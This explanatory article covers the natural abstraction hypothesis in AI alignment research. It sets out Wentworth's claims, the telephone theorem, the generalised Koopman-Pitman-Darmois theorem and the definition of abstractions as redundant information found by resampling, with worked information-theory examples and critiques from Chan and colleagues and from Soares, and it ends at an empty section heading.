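# The natural abstraction hypothesis and its formulation as redundant information

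## What the hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows small summaries of large systems, and that many different minds, human and artificial, end up using roughly the same summaries as concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has developed the hypothesis since about 2019, later with David Lorell.

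In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) describe an abstraction as a function F that turns a low-level system X into a summary F(X), which drops most of X's detail and keeps what some class of predictions needs. Their example, extended from one of Wentworth's, is a computer running a program. At the lowest level, electrons move through the chips, far too many for anyone to follow. An engineer who wants to know what the machine will print can ignore nearly all of that detail and track only the voltages at certain points, which predict the output almost as well. The engineer can then ignore the exact voltages too, and treat the chip as an idealised circuit of logic gates that pass ones and zeros. If a chip overheats and a gate misfires, this logical description gives the wrong answer, but with a good abstraction such failures are rare.

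Someone who threw away information at random would almost certainly keep useless details and lose crucial ones, so some abstractions are much better than others. Which abstraction is best depends on what a mind is trying to predict, so two minds could still disagree. But the argument goes on to claim that most minds need to predict similar things, because distant parts of the world affect one another only through a few channels that anyone could hope to track. A mouse running from a cat has no use for the motion of each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps the effects of that motion before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction of movement have lasting effects, and they would matter just as much to an animal with quite different aims.

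### Wentworth's wording

Wentworth stated the hypothesis in two parts in April 2021, and LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Natural Abstraction*, still uses his statement as its definition. The first part is that our physical world "abstracts well": for most systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself (it takes far fewer numbers to write down), and these summaries are exactly the high-level objects and concepts people typically use. The second part is that these abstractions are natural, meaning that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same ones.

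The word "exactly" makes this a strong claim. In a set of slides, Wentworth makes the milder claim that most human concepts work this way. That version is easier to believe but harder to refute, because any concept that doesn't fit can be counted as an exception.

Wentworth came to the question from biology and finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from 2022, he describes how biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information, kept a model of its surroundings and made decisions. Their equations, however, describe a dynamical system with some feedback loops, and nobody has a method for getting from those equations to the "model" the biologists talk about. He found the same gap in financial markets and sees it again in neural networks. In the interview, he uses "abstraction" to refer mostly to the structure of the world.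 He wants to keep this separate from how a mind organises itself internally, so that it means something to claim that the mind's organisation comes to reflect the world's structure.

The wording of the hypothesis has changed less than its mathematical formulation. The LessWrong index lists a toy model from December 2019 and a general account of abstraction from June 2020. A new formulation, "minimal latents", followed in December 2022, and another, "natural latents", a year later. The formal paper, Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents*, came out in September 2025.

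### Nine claims inside one hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: the world abstracts well, humans use the resulting abstractions, and other minds converge on them too. After checking their understanding with him, Chan and colleagues divide it more finely. They start with a background claim, numbered 0. The claims numbered 1 form the *universality hypothesis*, about minds, and those numbered 2 form the *redundant information hypothesis*, about the right mathematical description.

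- Claim 0: our universe abstracts well. Summaries exist that are vastly smaller than the systems they summarise and still work, as with the chip.
- Claim 1a: most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. Every mind is much smaller than the universe and has to discard nearly everything, so in principle each kind of mind could discard something different. The claim is that this doesn't happen. One observer of a spinning gear may track its speed, another its mass or temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it.
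- Claim 1b: the set of abstractions is roughly discrete. A mind could track the gear's rotational velocity $\omega$ and its temperature $T$. It could also track only the mixture $\omega^{\alpha} T^{\beta}$, and by sliding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ one gets a continuous family of slightly different concepts. According to this claim minds settle on $\omega$ and $T$ and leave the mixtures alone, apart from a little blur at the edges.
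- Claim 1c: any general-purpose mind can learn all of them. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but picks it up from very few examples once it starts falling.
- Claim 1d: humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of minds in question. (The converse isn't part of the claim. There may be natural abstractions that no human uses yet.)
- Claim 2a: natural abstractions are functions of redundantly encoded information, meaning information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system. Any small patch of the gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear turns, from the average velocity of the atoms in the patch and its distance from the axis. The velocity of a single atom is recorded nowhere else.
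- Claim 2b: there is an exact definition of this redundancy. Wentworth has proposed two, one that redraws variables repeatedly and asks what survives, and one that looks for the smallest variable that accounts for how the parts depend on each other.
- Claim 2c: most information in our universe is not redundant. Without this, claim 2a would be nearly empty, because almost anything would qualify.
- Claim 2d: the reasons are locality, noise and chaos. Physical interactions are local, so a fact can only reach a distant place through many layers in between. At each layer, variables that nobody is tracking blur it a little, and chaos makes the blurring fast. Whatever does get through must have passed from layer to layer almost without error, which means that every layer holds a copy.

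Claim 2a does not imply that every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. The mixture $\omega^{\alpha} T^{\beta}$ is such a function, since every patch of the gear carries both quantities, but it is the standard example of an *unnatural* abstraction. So redundancy can at best narrow down the candidates, and another criterion is needed to select $\omega$ and $T$.

Some of these claims are much riskier than others. Nearly everyone accepts some version of claim 0, and Wentworth points out in his slides that something like it has to be true fairly often for science to work. A weak form of 1a is also safe, because most possible summaries of a gear are useless to everyone. There is suggestive evidence for 1d. Researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and something like a concept of a tree inside networks that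 generate images.

Discreteness (1b) and learnability by any general mind (1c) are the bold claims. If discreteness fails, two minds can both have sensible, useful concepts that never exactly match, and it becomes unclear what "the same concept" means. A future AI might think entirely in natural abstractions and still be unintelligible to us if learnability fails. Chan and colleagues caution that even if 1c is true, a larger mind may track things in more detail than human cognition can handle. Wentworth told them that he was less confident of 2b, the exact definitions, than of most of the other claims.

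When Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2023, the theorems did little to support these claims. None of them implied any form of universality, showed that natural abstractions are discrete, or showed that the redundant part of a system is small. On the last point, Wentworth had once called the low-dimensionality of far-away summaries "basically proven". Chan and colleagues objected that the proofs did not address the dimension of the summary, and he conceded that he had claimed too much.

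The phrase "most cognitive systems" is also imprecise. Wentworth's working guess in 2023 was that the relevant class is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include animals and trained neural networks. Until someone defines the class precisely, two minds that fail to share a concept don't refute the hypothesis, because "most" allows exceptions. Wentworth still regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical, and he began the theoretical work to make tests possible.

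### Why alignment researchers care

One reason is that if AI systems form concepts close to ours, researchers can hope to find those concepts inside a system, tell which ones it is using, and perhaps direct it at something people want. In the best case, human values are themselves a natural abstraction that most AI systems learn, and even crude alignment methods might work. If universality is false, it makes more sense to work on *making* AI systems use human concepts. Wentworth thinks the question bears directly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. He thinks the hard part is matching structures in the network to structures in the world, which requires a mathematical account of what structures the world contains. Chan and colleagues agree about the goal, but they think interpretability researchers are already working on that matching and don't see what he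 thinks is missing.

The other reason is that people care about higher-level things such as their families, apples or music, not about quantum wavefunctions as such. A standard way to formalise values is with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. If the function's inputs are things like families and apples, a formal theory of values has to start with some account of what those things are. Wentworth hopes the same account would also help define "agency", "modularity" and other terms that the field uses without agreed definitions. Chan and colleagues find the argument about values plausible, but they are less sure that abstraction has to come first. They note that probability theory rests formally on measure theory, yet people can do a great deal of useful probability without it. They are more doubtful about "agency" and similar terms, which seem to them closer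 to mathematical concepts than to physical ones such as "tree".

### Equal predictions, different insides

An old problem in philosophy underlies all this, one that Wentworth and Lorell credit W. V. Quine with making widely known. Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structure. Suppose two lights are both on half the time and both off the other half. One observer thinks a hidden switch controls both. Another thinks there is no switch, and that the first light goes on at random while the second copies it. The two observers will always agree about what comes next as long as they only watch, though unscrewing a bulb might show who is right. The first observer's model contains a concept, the switch, that has no counterpart in the second's.

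If this were the normal condition of minds, we would have little reason to expect an AI's concepts to match anyone's, however good its predictions were. But some evidence suggests that concepts do match across minds. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so a baby must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before it hears the word. They also mention that researchers keep finding human-interpretable structure in neural networks, and that engineers can graft parts of one network onto another, or merge two networks, with working results. This evidence doesn't guarantee a match, and their *natural latents* are an attempt to state the conditions under which one observer can be certain that another's model contains the information in a given concept.

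### The information theory needed later

The later arguments measure information in bits, and the following example illustrates most of the concepts they use. Ann tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, $X_1$. Ben copies Ann's record but gets it wrong one time in ten, which gives $X_2$. Cara copies Ben's record with the same error rate, which gives $X_3$.

The *entropy* of a variable is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value:

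$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

For Ann's toss this is 1 bit. The *conditional entropy* $H(X_1|X_2)$ measures the uncertainty about the toss that remains after seeing Ben's slip, which here is 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the *mutual information* $I(X_1;X_2)$, the number of bits that Ben's slip saves in specifying Ann's result. A copy that is right nine times in ten saves much less than 0.9 bits because nobody knows which copies are wrong.

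Cara's slip disagrees with Ann's 18% of the time (exactly one of the two copyings has to go wrong, and $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$), and the mutual information between them is only 0.32 bits. Cara's slip adds no information about the toss for someone who already has Ben's, because everything she knew about it came through Ben. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are therefore *conditionally independent* given $X_2$, or in symbols $I(X_1;X_3|X_2) = 0$. The sequence is a *Markov chain*, written $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, which means that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. Information about the starting point cannot increase along such a chain.

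Variables can also be conditionally independent without forming a chain. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a die with an unknown bias. Each roll gives information about the bias and therefore about the other rolls, so the rolls are independent only given the bias. The rolls are the *observables*, and the bias is a *latent variable*, something in the observer's model that explains the observables but that nobody observes directly.

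Real cases are only ever approximately like this, so the theory needs a measure of how wrong an approximation is. It uses the *KL divergence* of a true distribution $P$ from a model $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose somebody wrongly models Ann's and Ben's slips as two unrelated fair coins, giving all four combinations probability 0.25. The true probabilities are 0.45 for each matching pair and 0.05 for each mismatched pair, and the divergence is 0.53 bits. This equals the mutual information, because mutual information is the divergence of the true distribution from a model in which the two variables are independent. So "these variables are independent to within 0.1 bits" means that their mutual information is at most 0.1 bits. Wentworth and Lorell show that the same measure reduces to conditional entropy when the claim is that one variable determines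 another, so Ben's slip determines Ann's toss to within 0.47 bits.

The computer's voltages are a good abstraction of its electrons if, given the voltages, everything else about the electrons is nearly independent of what the program prints.

### Who holds which position

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts converge by default to a large extent, and they want theorems that establish when convergence is guaranteed. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider abstraction an important topic and find much of the hypothesis plausible based on examples, but they don't think the theorems should persuade anyone of its main claims.

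Since December 2022, Charlie Steiner has objected that there may be too many natural abstractions, all very similar, to be useful for alignment, and that AI systems may not learn enough of them. Chan and colleagues read this as doubt about claims 1b and 1c. Steven Byrnes argued in February 2023 that the work doesn't address the most important obstacles to alignment, an objection that could hold even if the hypothesis is true. Martín Soto, writing in February 2024 after a conversation with Wentworth, holds that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) discusses many of the same issues but approaches them differently.

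The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position in between. Its model is convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast, while squid, which have no spine, solved the same problem with a different shape. On this view, minds converge because they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, but they may stop agreeing when the architecture or the training changes. Machine-learning researchers have a related conjecture, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that it was prompted in part by studies that found more similarity among powerful models than among weak ones. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes researchers who question what such similarity scores mean.

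## Information that survives over distance: the telephone theorem

Wentworth's first formal theory rested on the idea that noise and chaos destroy most information before it travels far, with a gas in a box as the clearest example. If this idea is right, a useful concept summarizes the information that survives, and physics determines which information that is, independently of any mind.

### The ideal gas

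A box holds N molecules that collide with one another and with the walls. Each has a position and a momentum in three dimensions, so a full description takes at least 6N numbers (*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, 2006). Suppose an observer measures all of them very precisely, but not perfectly. Each collision between molecules multiplies the observer's uncertainty, because a small error in a molecule's position becomes a larger error in where it goes next. If the factor were ten, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after about twenty collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Better instruments would barely help, since measuring ten more decimal places would delay this by only about ten collisions.

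Some quantities survive the collisions, which move energy between molecules but don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* (2025) that after a short time, the observer can do no better than to predict from these three quantities using the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how molecular speeds are spread out at a given temperature. An alien or a superintelligence with any uncertainty about the starting state would end up with the same three numbers.

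Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the point by asking for the velocity of particle number 57 after a long wait. Someone who knew the initial state exactly and could compute every collision would get the right answer, but everyone else would get the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. There is nothing useful to find between the energy and a perfect simulation, so a slightly cleverer physicist can't improve the prediction slightly by finding a further quantity, which Soares calls "double-energy".

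The hope is that ordinary concepts such as "tree" and "window" are at least somewhat like energy. But windows are not conserved the way energy is, so the argument must extend to noisy systems, and to distance as well as time.

### The theorem and its proof

The telephone theorem is named after the game in which each player whispers a message to the next. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth observes that the words of the message rarely survive a long line of players, but its length may survive because people pass on the length fairly reliably.

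Let $X_0 \to X_1 \to X_2 \to \dots$ be a Markov chain, such as the successive whispers. Someone who hears only $X_t$ can work out how probable each possible starting message is. This list of probabilities is the summary at step $t$:

$$f_t(X_t) = P(X_0 \mid X_t)$$

The summary $f_t(X_t)$ keeps all the information in $X_t$ about $X_0$, so it is a *sufficient statistic*. According to the theorem, $f_t(X_t)$ converges as $t$ grows, so when $t$ is large, the summary is almost the same at every later step.

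The proof starts from the fact that there are two ways to add up the information that $X_t$ and a later $X_s$ jointly give about $X_0$:

$$I(X_0;X_t) + I(X_0;X_s|X_t) = I(X_0;X_s) + I(X_0;X_t|X_s)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $X_s$ adds nothing about the start for someone who already has $X_t$. Rearranging gives

$$I(X_0;X_t) - I(X_0;X_s) = I(X_0;X_t|X_s) \ge 0$$

So information about the start can only fall or stay level. Since it can't go below zero, it approaches some limit if it is finite to begin with. Once it is close to that limit, little more can be lost, so $I(X_0;X_t|X_s)$ must be tiny for every later $s$.

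That quantity is also an average KL divergence:

$$I(X_0;X_t|X_s) = E\big[D_{KL}\big(P(X_0|X_t)\,\|\,P(X_0|X_s)\big)\big]$$

The two distributions inside the brackets are the summaries $f_t(X_t)$ and $f_s(X_s)$. If the average divergence between them is close to zero, they nearly agree except in rare cases, and a sequence whose later members all nearly agree has a limit.

When a step loses no information, the divergence is zero and the two summaries are equal with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*, meaning that some function of $X_t$ always equals some function of $X_{t+1}$. His 2021 proof covers only this exact case. Chan and colleagues supplied the argument for the limit.

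Wentworth applies the theorem to physical systems by replacing the players with layers. If a thermometer stands some distance from a toaster, information about the toaster has to cross every layer of air in between to reach it. Each layer is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make everything on one side independent of everything on the other. A sequence of nested blankets forms a Markov chain. If the air is systematically cooler than the toaster, no information is lost, because anyone who knows the pattern can correct for it. Unpredictable air currents, however, destroy information. For the gas, the layers are snapshots of the whole box at successive times, and the constraints are the conservation laws.

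### Two bits, one of them noisy

To illustrate the convergence, suppose the state consists of two fair bits. At each step, the system copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1.

After $t$ steps the second bit differs from its starting value with probability

$$q_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.8^t\right)$$

and the information it still carries about its start is $1 - H(q_t)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The first two steps match Ben's and Cara's copies of the coin toss, with 0.53 and 0.32 bits. The figure then falls to 0.08 after five steps and about 0.008 after ten. In total, then, the state carries 2 bits about its start at the outset, 1.53 after one step and 1.008 after ten, and the total approaches 1.

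The summaries converge too. An observer who sees the state after one step is certain of the first bit's original value and 90% confident of the second's. After ten steps, the observer is still certain of the first but only 55% confident of the second. In the limit, the summary is that the first bit has kept its original value and the second could have started as either 0 or 1. Ordinary noise is enough to cause this loss of information, even without chaos.

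### Information that survives without exact conservation

In his September 2021 progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth summarized the theorem with the slogan that in the long run all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost". That is true of the two bits above, but not in general.

Suppose that the noise dies down, so that the second bit flips at step $t$ with probability $1/(4t^2)$: a quarter at the first step, a sixteenth at the second, and so on. There is a chance of a flip at every step, however late. But the chances shrink so fast that the expected number of flips over all time is only 0.41, and with probability $2/\pi$, or about 64%, the bit never flips at all. The information that the second bit carries about its start goes as follows:

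| Steps | Flip probability always 0.1 | Flip probability $1/(4t^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 bits | 0.189 bits |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.104 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.095 |

About a tenth of a bit survives forever, so an observer at any distance can guess the starting value correctly 68% of the time, even though every step loses some information. For any information to survive, the flip probability must fall to zero fast enough. If it were $1/(4t)$ instead of $1/(4t^2)$, the flips would eventually erase everything.

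Wentworth knew about this and devoted a section of *The Telephone Theorem* to it, under the name "The Big Loophole". His example is a piece of string. Somebody cuts two new strings to match its length, with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. Every individual string drifts further and further from the original length. But the number of strings doubles each time, so the errors increasingly cancel in the average. The average of the $n$th generation is a measurement of the original string with error variance

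$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

which never exceeds $\sigma^2$. Even after infinitely many generations, the strings together are as good as one direct measurement of the original.

The difference between the averages of two successive generations keeps shrinking, but with continuous errors the probability that they are exactly equal is zero at every generation. Chan and colleagues warn that "deterministic in the limit" is easily misread as meaning that exact equality fails less and less often. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that appears only in the limit is an average of this kind, but he had no proof.

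### How big is the surviving summary?

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires small summaries, but the telephone theorem does not limit their size. If we replace the one conserved bit in the two-bit example with a million conserved bits, the theorem still holds and the summary still converges, but the summary now takes a million bits to write down. The theorem holds even for a chain that never loses any information.

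When Wentworth withdrew his claim that small summaries were "basically proven", he said he had been treating "deterministic constraint" as more or less implying "low-dimensional", based on intuitions from physics. He conceded that other people had no way to see why this should be so, and that it was arguably not true in general. A gas happens to have few conserved quantities, but the theorem doesn't explain why a forest should also have few.

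Nor does it guarantee that anyone could recognise the summary as a concept. $f_t(X_t)$ is a probability distribution over every possible starting state, and Chan and colleagues think that writing it as an unspecified function $f$ makes it too easy to imagine something like "temperature" in its place. One reader, commenting under *The Telephone Theorem*, found the mathematics nearly tautological: to predict $X_0$ it is enough to keep the probabilities of $X_0$, and nobody can go on losing information for ever. (The same reader called the proof "not trivial" and the result interesting anyway.)

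The reader also spotted a mismatch between the theorem and its intended use. In the theorem, $X_0$ stays fixed and the observer moves away from it. But someone who forms a concept of a nearby tree wants it to help predict many things in different places. Each of these has its own chain of layers and its own summary, and the theorem doesn't limit the total size of the summaries. Wentworth listed this as an open question in September 2021, asking whether all the features relevant in different "directions" could somehow be compressed.

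### The simulations of 2021

Other evidence was needed that the summaries are small, and Wentworth originally planned to get it by computing them. He would run detailed simulations of physical systems, measure how much information distant parts share, and check whether people would recognise the result as a concept. By early 2021 he had a program that worked for linear systems, in which every variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise.

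Covariance measures how far variables rise and fall together. In a linear system with normally distributed noise, it captures all the dependence between two sets of variables. One can arrange the covariances between a patch of the system and a distant patch in a table, then break the table down into channels, each linking one combination of variables in the first patch to one combination in the second. The strengths of the channels are the table's *singular values*. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Wentworth's slides, lists singular values of 598,000, 121, 0.191, 0.00103 and 0.000201. The strongest channel is almost 5,000 times stronger than the second, which is over 600 times stronger than the third. So a single number computed from the patch, or perhaps two, would account for nearly all of the linear dependence.

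This striking pattern is what the hypothesis predicts. But it comes from a single list of singular values, which depend on the units of measurement, and covariance can miss nonlinear dependence.

Wentworth planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions, but this failed almost immediately. The state of a chaotic system keeps returning arbitrarily close to earlier states without ever repeating exactly. Within a small region, the paths look nearly straight, and a linear approximation leaves out the long loops outside the region that bring them back. One can measure locally how fast neighbouring paths separate, but Wentworth needed to know which information the chaos would eventually destroy, and this cannot be determined locally.

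The size of the probability table was also a problem. If each patch of wood in a chair has ten possible states, a table of the exact probabilities for twenty patches in one part needs $10^{20}$ entries for each possible state of a given set of patches in another part. Brains don't store anything like this, so there must be a more compact form.

Both problems pushed Wentworth towards statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, which often deals with chaotic systems and has conserved quantities as one of its main tools. He had already proved that only a deterministic constraint can conserve information perfectly, but had dropped the result as a dead end because he wanted something for noisy systems. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realised that falling mutual information must level off, and that the abandoned result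 described what happens when it does. He particularly liked that finding constraints means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than computing huge sums over every possible state.

At that point he hoped for a program that would take in a simulation and output its natural abstractions, but it was not ready on schedule. In his 2022 update he reported that attempts to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid world with fixed rules, had basically not worked. An experiment on a network that generates images had gone better, but he hadn't written it up.

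### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The other tool from statistical mechanics is a class of probability distributions called the *exponential family*. A distribution of $x$ with unknown parameter $\theta$ belongs to it if one can write it as

$$P(x\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,h(x)\,e^{\lambda(\theta)\cdot g(x)}$$

Here $g(x)$ is a short list of numbers computed from the data, $\lambda(\theta)$ is a list of the same length computed from the parameter, $h(x)$ doesn't involve the parameter, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product $\lambda(\theta)\cdot g(x)$ is the only term that depends on both the data and the parameter.

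This allows small summaries. For the normal distribution, $g(x)$ is $(x, x^2)$, so to estimate the mean and variance of a thousand people's heights, one can add up the heights, add up their squares, and discard the measurements. The Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with much heavier tails, has no such summary. To keep all the information in a thousand samples about its centre, one has to keep all thousand values.

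In the 1930s Koopman, Pitman and Darmois independently proved that, for independent samples from the same distribution, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic that stays the same size as samples accumulate. *KPD is a weak obstruction* points out that this holds only when the range of possible values doesn't depend on the parameter. For example, if the samples are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest one is a sufficient statistic, even though these distributions aren't an exponential family. The theorem also needs smoothness conditions, because otherwise a single number made by interleaving the digits of a thousand numbers would count as a one-dimensional summary.

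Parts of a physical system are neither independent nor identical, so Wentworth generalised the theorem. His version covers variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ in a sparse network, where each depends directly on only a few others (its "parents"). Suppose that a list of only $D$ numbers summarises everything in the variables that bears on $\Theta$. Then the distribution must have the form

$$P(X|\Theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\Theta)}\, e^{\lambda(\Theta)\cdot\sum_{i\notin E} g_i(X_i, X_{pa(i)})} \prod_{i\notin E} P(X_i|X_{pa(i)},\Theta_0) \prod_{i\in E} P(X_i|X_{pa(i)},\Theta)$$

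where $pa(i)$ are the parents of variable $i$, $\Theta_0$ is a fixed reference value, and $E$ is a set of exceptions. Outside the exceptions, $\Theta$ affects the system only through a sum of local terms. If each variable has at most $k$ others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than $k^2D$ exceptions. With $k = 6$, $D = 10$ and a million variables, this means fewer than 360 exceptions.

The proof compares each value of $\Theta$ with the reference value and takes logarithms, which turns the distribution into a sum of many terms that each involve a few neighbouring variables. This sum must be computable from $D$ numbers. A few terms can use up those numbers in idiosyncratic ways, and these terms become the exceptions. The remaining terms must share the same numbers, which smooth functions can do only if their contributions are added together. Chan and colleagues wrote out a formal version,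 but some regularity conditions still need to be clarified.

Wentworth hoped that this was the compact form he'd been looking for. Exponential families are also *maximum entropy* distributions, meaning that they result from fixing the average values of some features and otherwise assuming as little as possible. In a gas, fixing the average energy gives the Boltzmann distribution, in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Perhaps every natural abstraction has this form, with the conserved quantities from the telephone theorem as the features. A mind could then store a few functions instead of an enormous table.

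Wentworth gave two partial arguments for this in *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022). In one, each step of the telephone chain blends the distributions of $X_0$ from the step before. Blending can't reduce entropy on average, so entropy should rise until only the conserved averages limit it. He called this argument "hand-wavy", though he had checked the result by computer on small systems. The argument also follows information along a single line, so it can't show that the features are sums of local terms.

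The other argument was meant to supply those local terms. It starts with a state $X^0$, redraws the variables one at a time until only redundantly stored information remains, and applies the generalised theorem to the final state $X$, with $X^0$ as $\Theta$. For this to work, the remaining information has to be low-dimensional, and $P(X|X^0)$ has to follow the same sparse network as the original system. Wentworth believed he could prove the claim about the network, but his proof was wrong, and by March 2023 he had told Chan and colleagues that he saw an 80% chance that the claim itself was false. The generalised theorem still holds, but nobody has shown that it applies to abstractions.

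### Soares's review

Soares published a review of Wentworth's work in March 2023, less than two weeks after Chan and colleagues published theirs. He wanted the programme to succeed, having pursued much the same hope some years earlier, and he had questioned Wentworth at length about the details.

Soares objected that the generalised theorem assumes what most needs explaining. The parameter $\Theta$ can be small even when $G$, the summary of what the data reveal about $\Theta$, is large, though Wentworth had been reasoning as if a small $\Theta$ were enough. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, for example, is a single number, but the only adequate summary of the data is the entire data set. A thermometer works because a few molecules bumping against it are enough to estimate the energy of the whole gas easily. Soares wanted to know why so much of the world allows such easily obtained summaries,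 which the theorem assumes rather than explains. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems". He had already acknowledged in a comment on *Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints* that the theorem has a related limit. It doesn't rule out high-dimensional correlations over long distances, so some other argument has to.

Soares concentrated on a relative of the telephone theorem that involves redrawing variables, and his other main complaint was that it holds only for infinitely many variables. He discovered this when he tried to build small examples. He then found a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system was not the limit of the mutual information in larger and larger finite ones, so one can't treat the infinite result as a good approximation to a big finite system. He wrote that the theorem was therefore no help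 in understanding windows, because there are only finitely many of them.

This is less of a problem for the telephone theorem, because its proof includes a result about finite chains. Information about the start never increases, so if there are 2 bits of it to begin with, at most 20 steps can each lose 0.1 bits or more. In a chain of a thousand steps, at least 980 must each lose less than 0.1 bits. But this doesn't show what information those steps pass on or how much of it there is, which is what Soares asked.

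Soares also thought that Wentworth read too much into his results. *The Telephone Theorem* claims that its theorems show human abstractions to be estimates of deterministic constraints, but Soares couldn't trace this claim back to the mathematics. His criticism seems fair, because the claim depends on a further premise, that human concepts summarise information relevant at a distance, which Wentworth stated as a belief but did not prove. Soares guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals. On balance, he was still enthusiastic about the direction of the research.

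Chan and colleagues had independently raised the problem of infinite limits. In his reply to them, Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right approach and admitted that they had been harder than he expected. In *The Plan*, he states the telephone theorem without a limit: information that travels a nontrivial time or distance must be *approximately* conserved.

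## Abstractions as redundantly encoded information

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on a chain of layers that someone has to choose. Information about a gear's rotation can travel in towards the axle or out through the air, and each route has its own layers and its own summary. In 2022, Wentworth proposed a definition that needs only a list of variables and their joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of their values.

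John Wentworth based his definition of abstractions as redundant information on his Telephone Theorem. Information that travels far through a system leaves a copy in every layer it passes through, so he defined abstractions by these copies, without reference to distance.

### Gears and pencils

In the gear, the copies are in small patches of the surface, each a few nanometres across and containing about a hundred atoms. Someone could measure any patch to find how fast the gear turns, and anyone who knows the speed can predict the average motion in every other patch, though not the random jiggling of its atoms.

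The concept of a pencil works in the same way. Someone who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core inside a wooden case can learn this by examining almost any pencil, and can then predict what is inside the next one. Pencils are scattered around the world with no obvious sequence of layers between them, so the older definition explained little about what they share.

Some concepts, such as number, fit the redundancy definition less well. One reader pointed out that a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on a bedroom floor are three objects, but nobody could discover the "three" by examining the rug. Comparing many groups of three things might work, but somebody has to pick out the groups first, and the things in a group may have nothing else in common.

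### What survives resampling

To make "stored in many places" exact, Wentworth uses *resampling*. Start with values $X^0 = (X^0_1,\dots,X^0_n)$ drawn from the joint distribution. Pick one variable at random, throw its value away, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others:

$$X_i^{t+1} \sim P(X_i \mid X_{\neq i} = X^t_{\neq i})$$

The process then repeats with another variable. If the variables are pencils, the replacement for a discarded pencil will have a graphite core, because all the others have one, but the tooth marks on the old pencil are permanently lost. In the gear, a redrawn patch jiggles differently but has the same average motion.

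Let $X^\infty$ be the state after the process has run for a very long time. The amount of redundant information in the system is

$$I(X^0; X^\infty)$$

and the function $F(X^0) = P(X^\infty \mid X^0)$ holds that information, just as the list of probabilities did in the telephone theorem.

Suppose the system is two bits that are always equal, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we throw away either bit, we can recover it exactly from the other. The process never changes either bit, so $I(X^0;X^\infty)$ is 1 bit.

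Now suppose the two bits are equal with probability 0.99. Each redraw copies the other bit with a 1% chance of error, so errors accumulate as in a game of telephone. The information about the original value falls to 0.92 bits after one copy, 0.56 after ten, 0.10 after fifty and 0.013 after a hundred, and it approaches zero as the copying continues.

This result is awkward because the two systems are almost the same. Ordinary mutual information between the bits is 1 in the first system and 0.92 in the second, but the resampling definition gives 1 and 0.

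In any finite system where every combination of values has nonzero probability, the redundant information is exactly zero. Redrawing variables one at a time can lead from any state to any other, so by a standard theorem about Markov chains, the process ends up with the same distribution wherever it started. This makes $X^\infty$ independent of $X^0$. Redundant information can exist only if some combinations are impossible and the remaining states fall into groups that single redraws can't connect. The redundant information is then which group the system began in. For two bits that are always equal, the groups are 00 and 11.

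Few events in physical systems are strictly impossible. Random thermal motion could make the atoms in one patch of the gear average out to the wrong speed, and that possibility alone makes the gear's redundant information zero as well. Soares had trouble building small examples for the same reason.

### Infinite systems, or fewer steps

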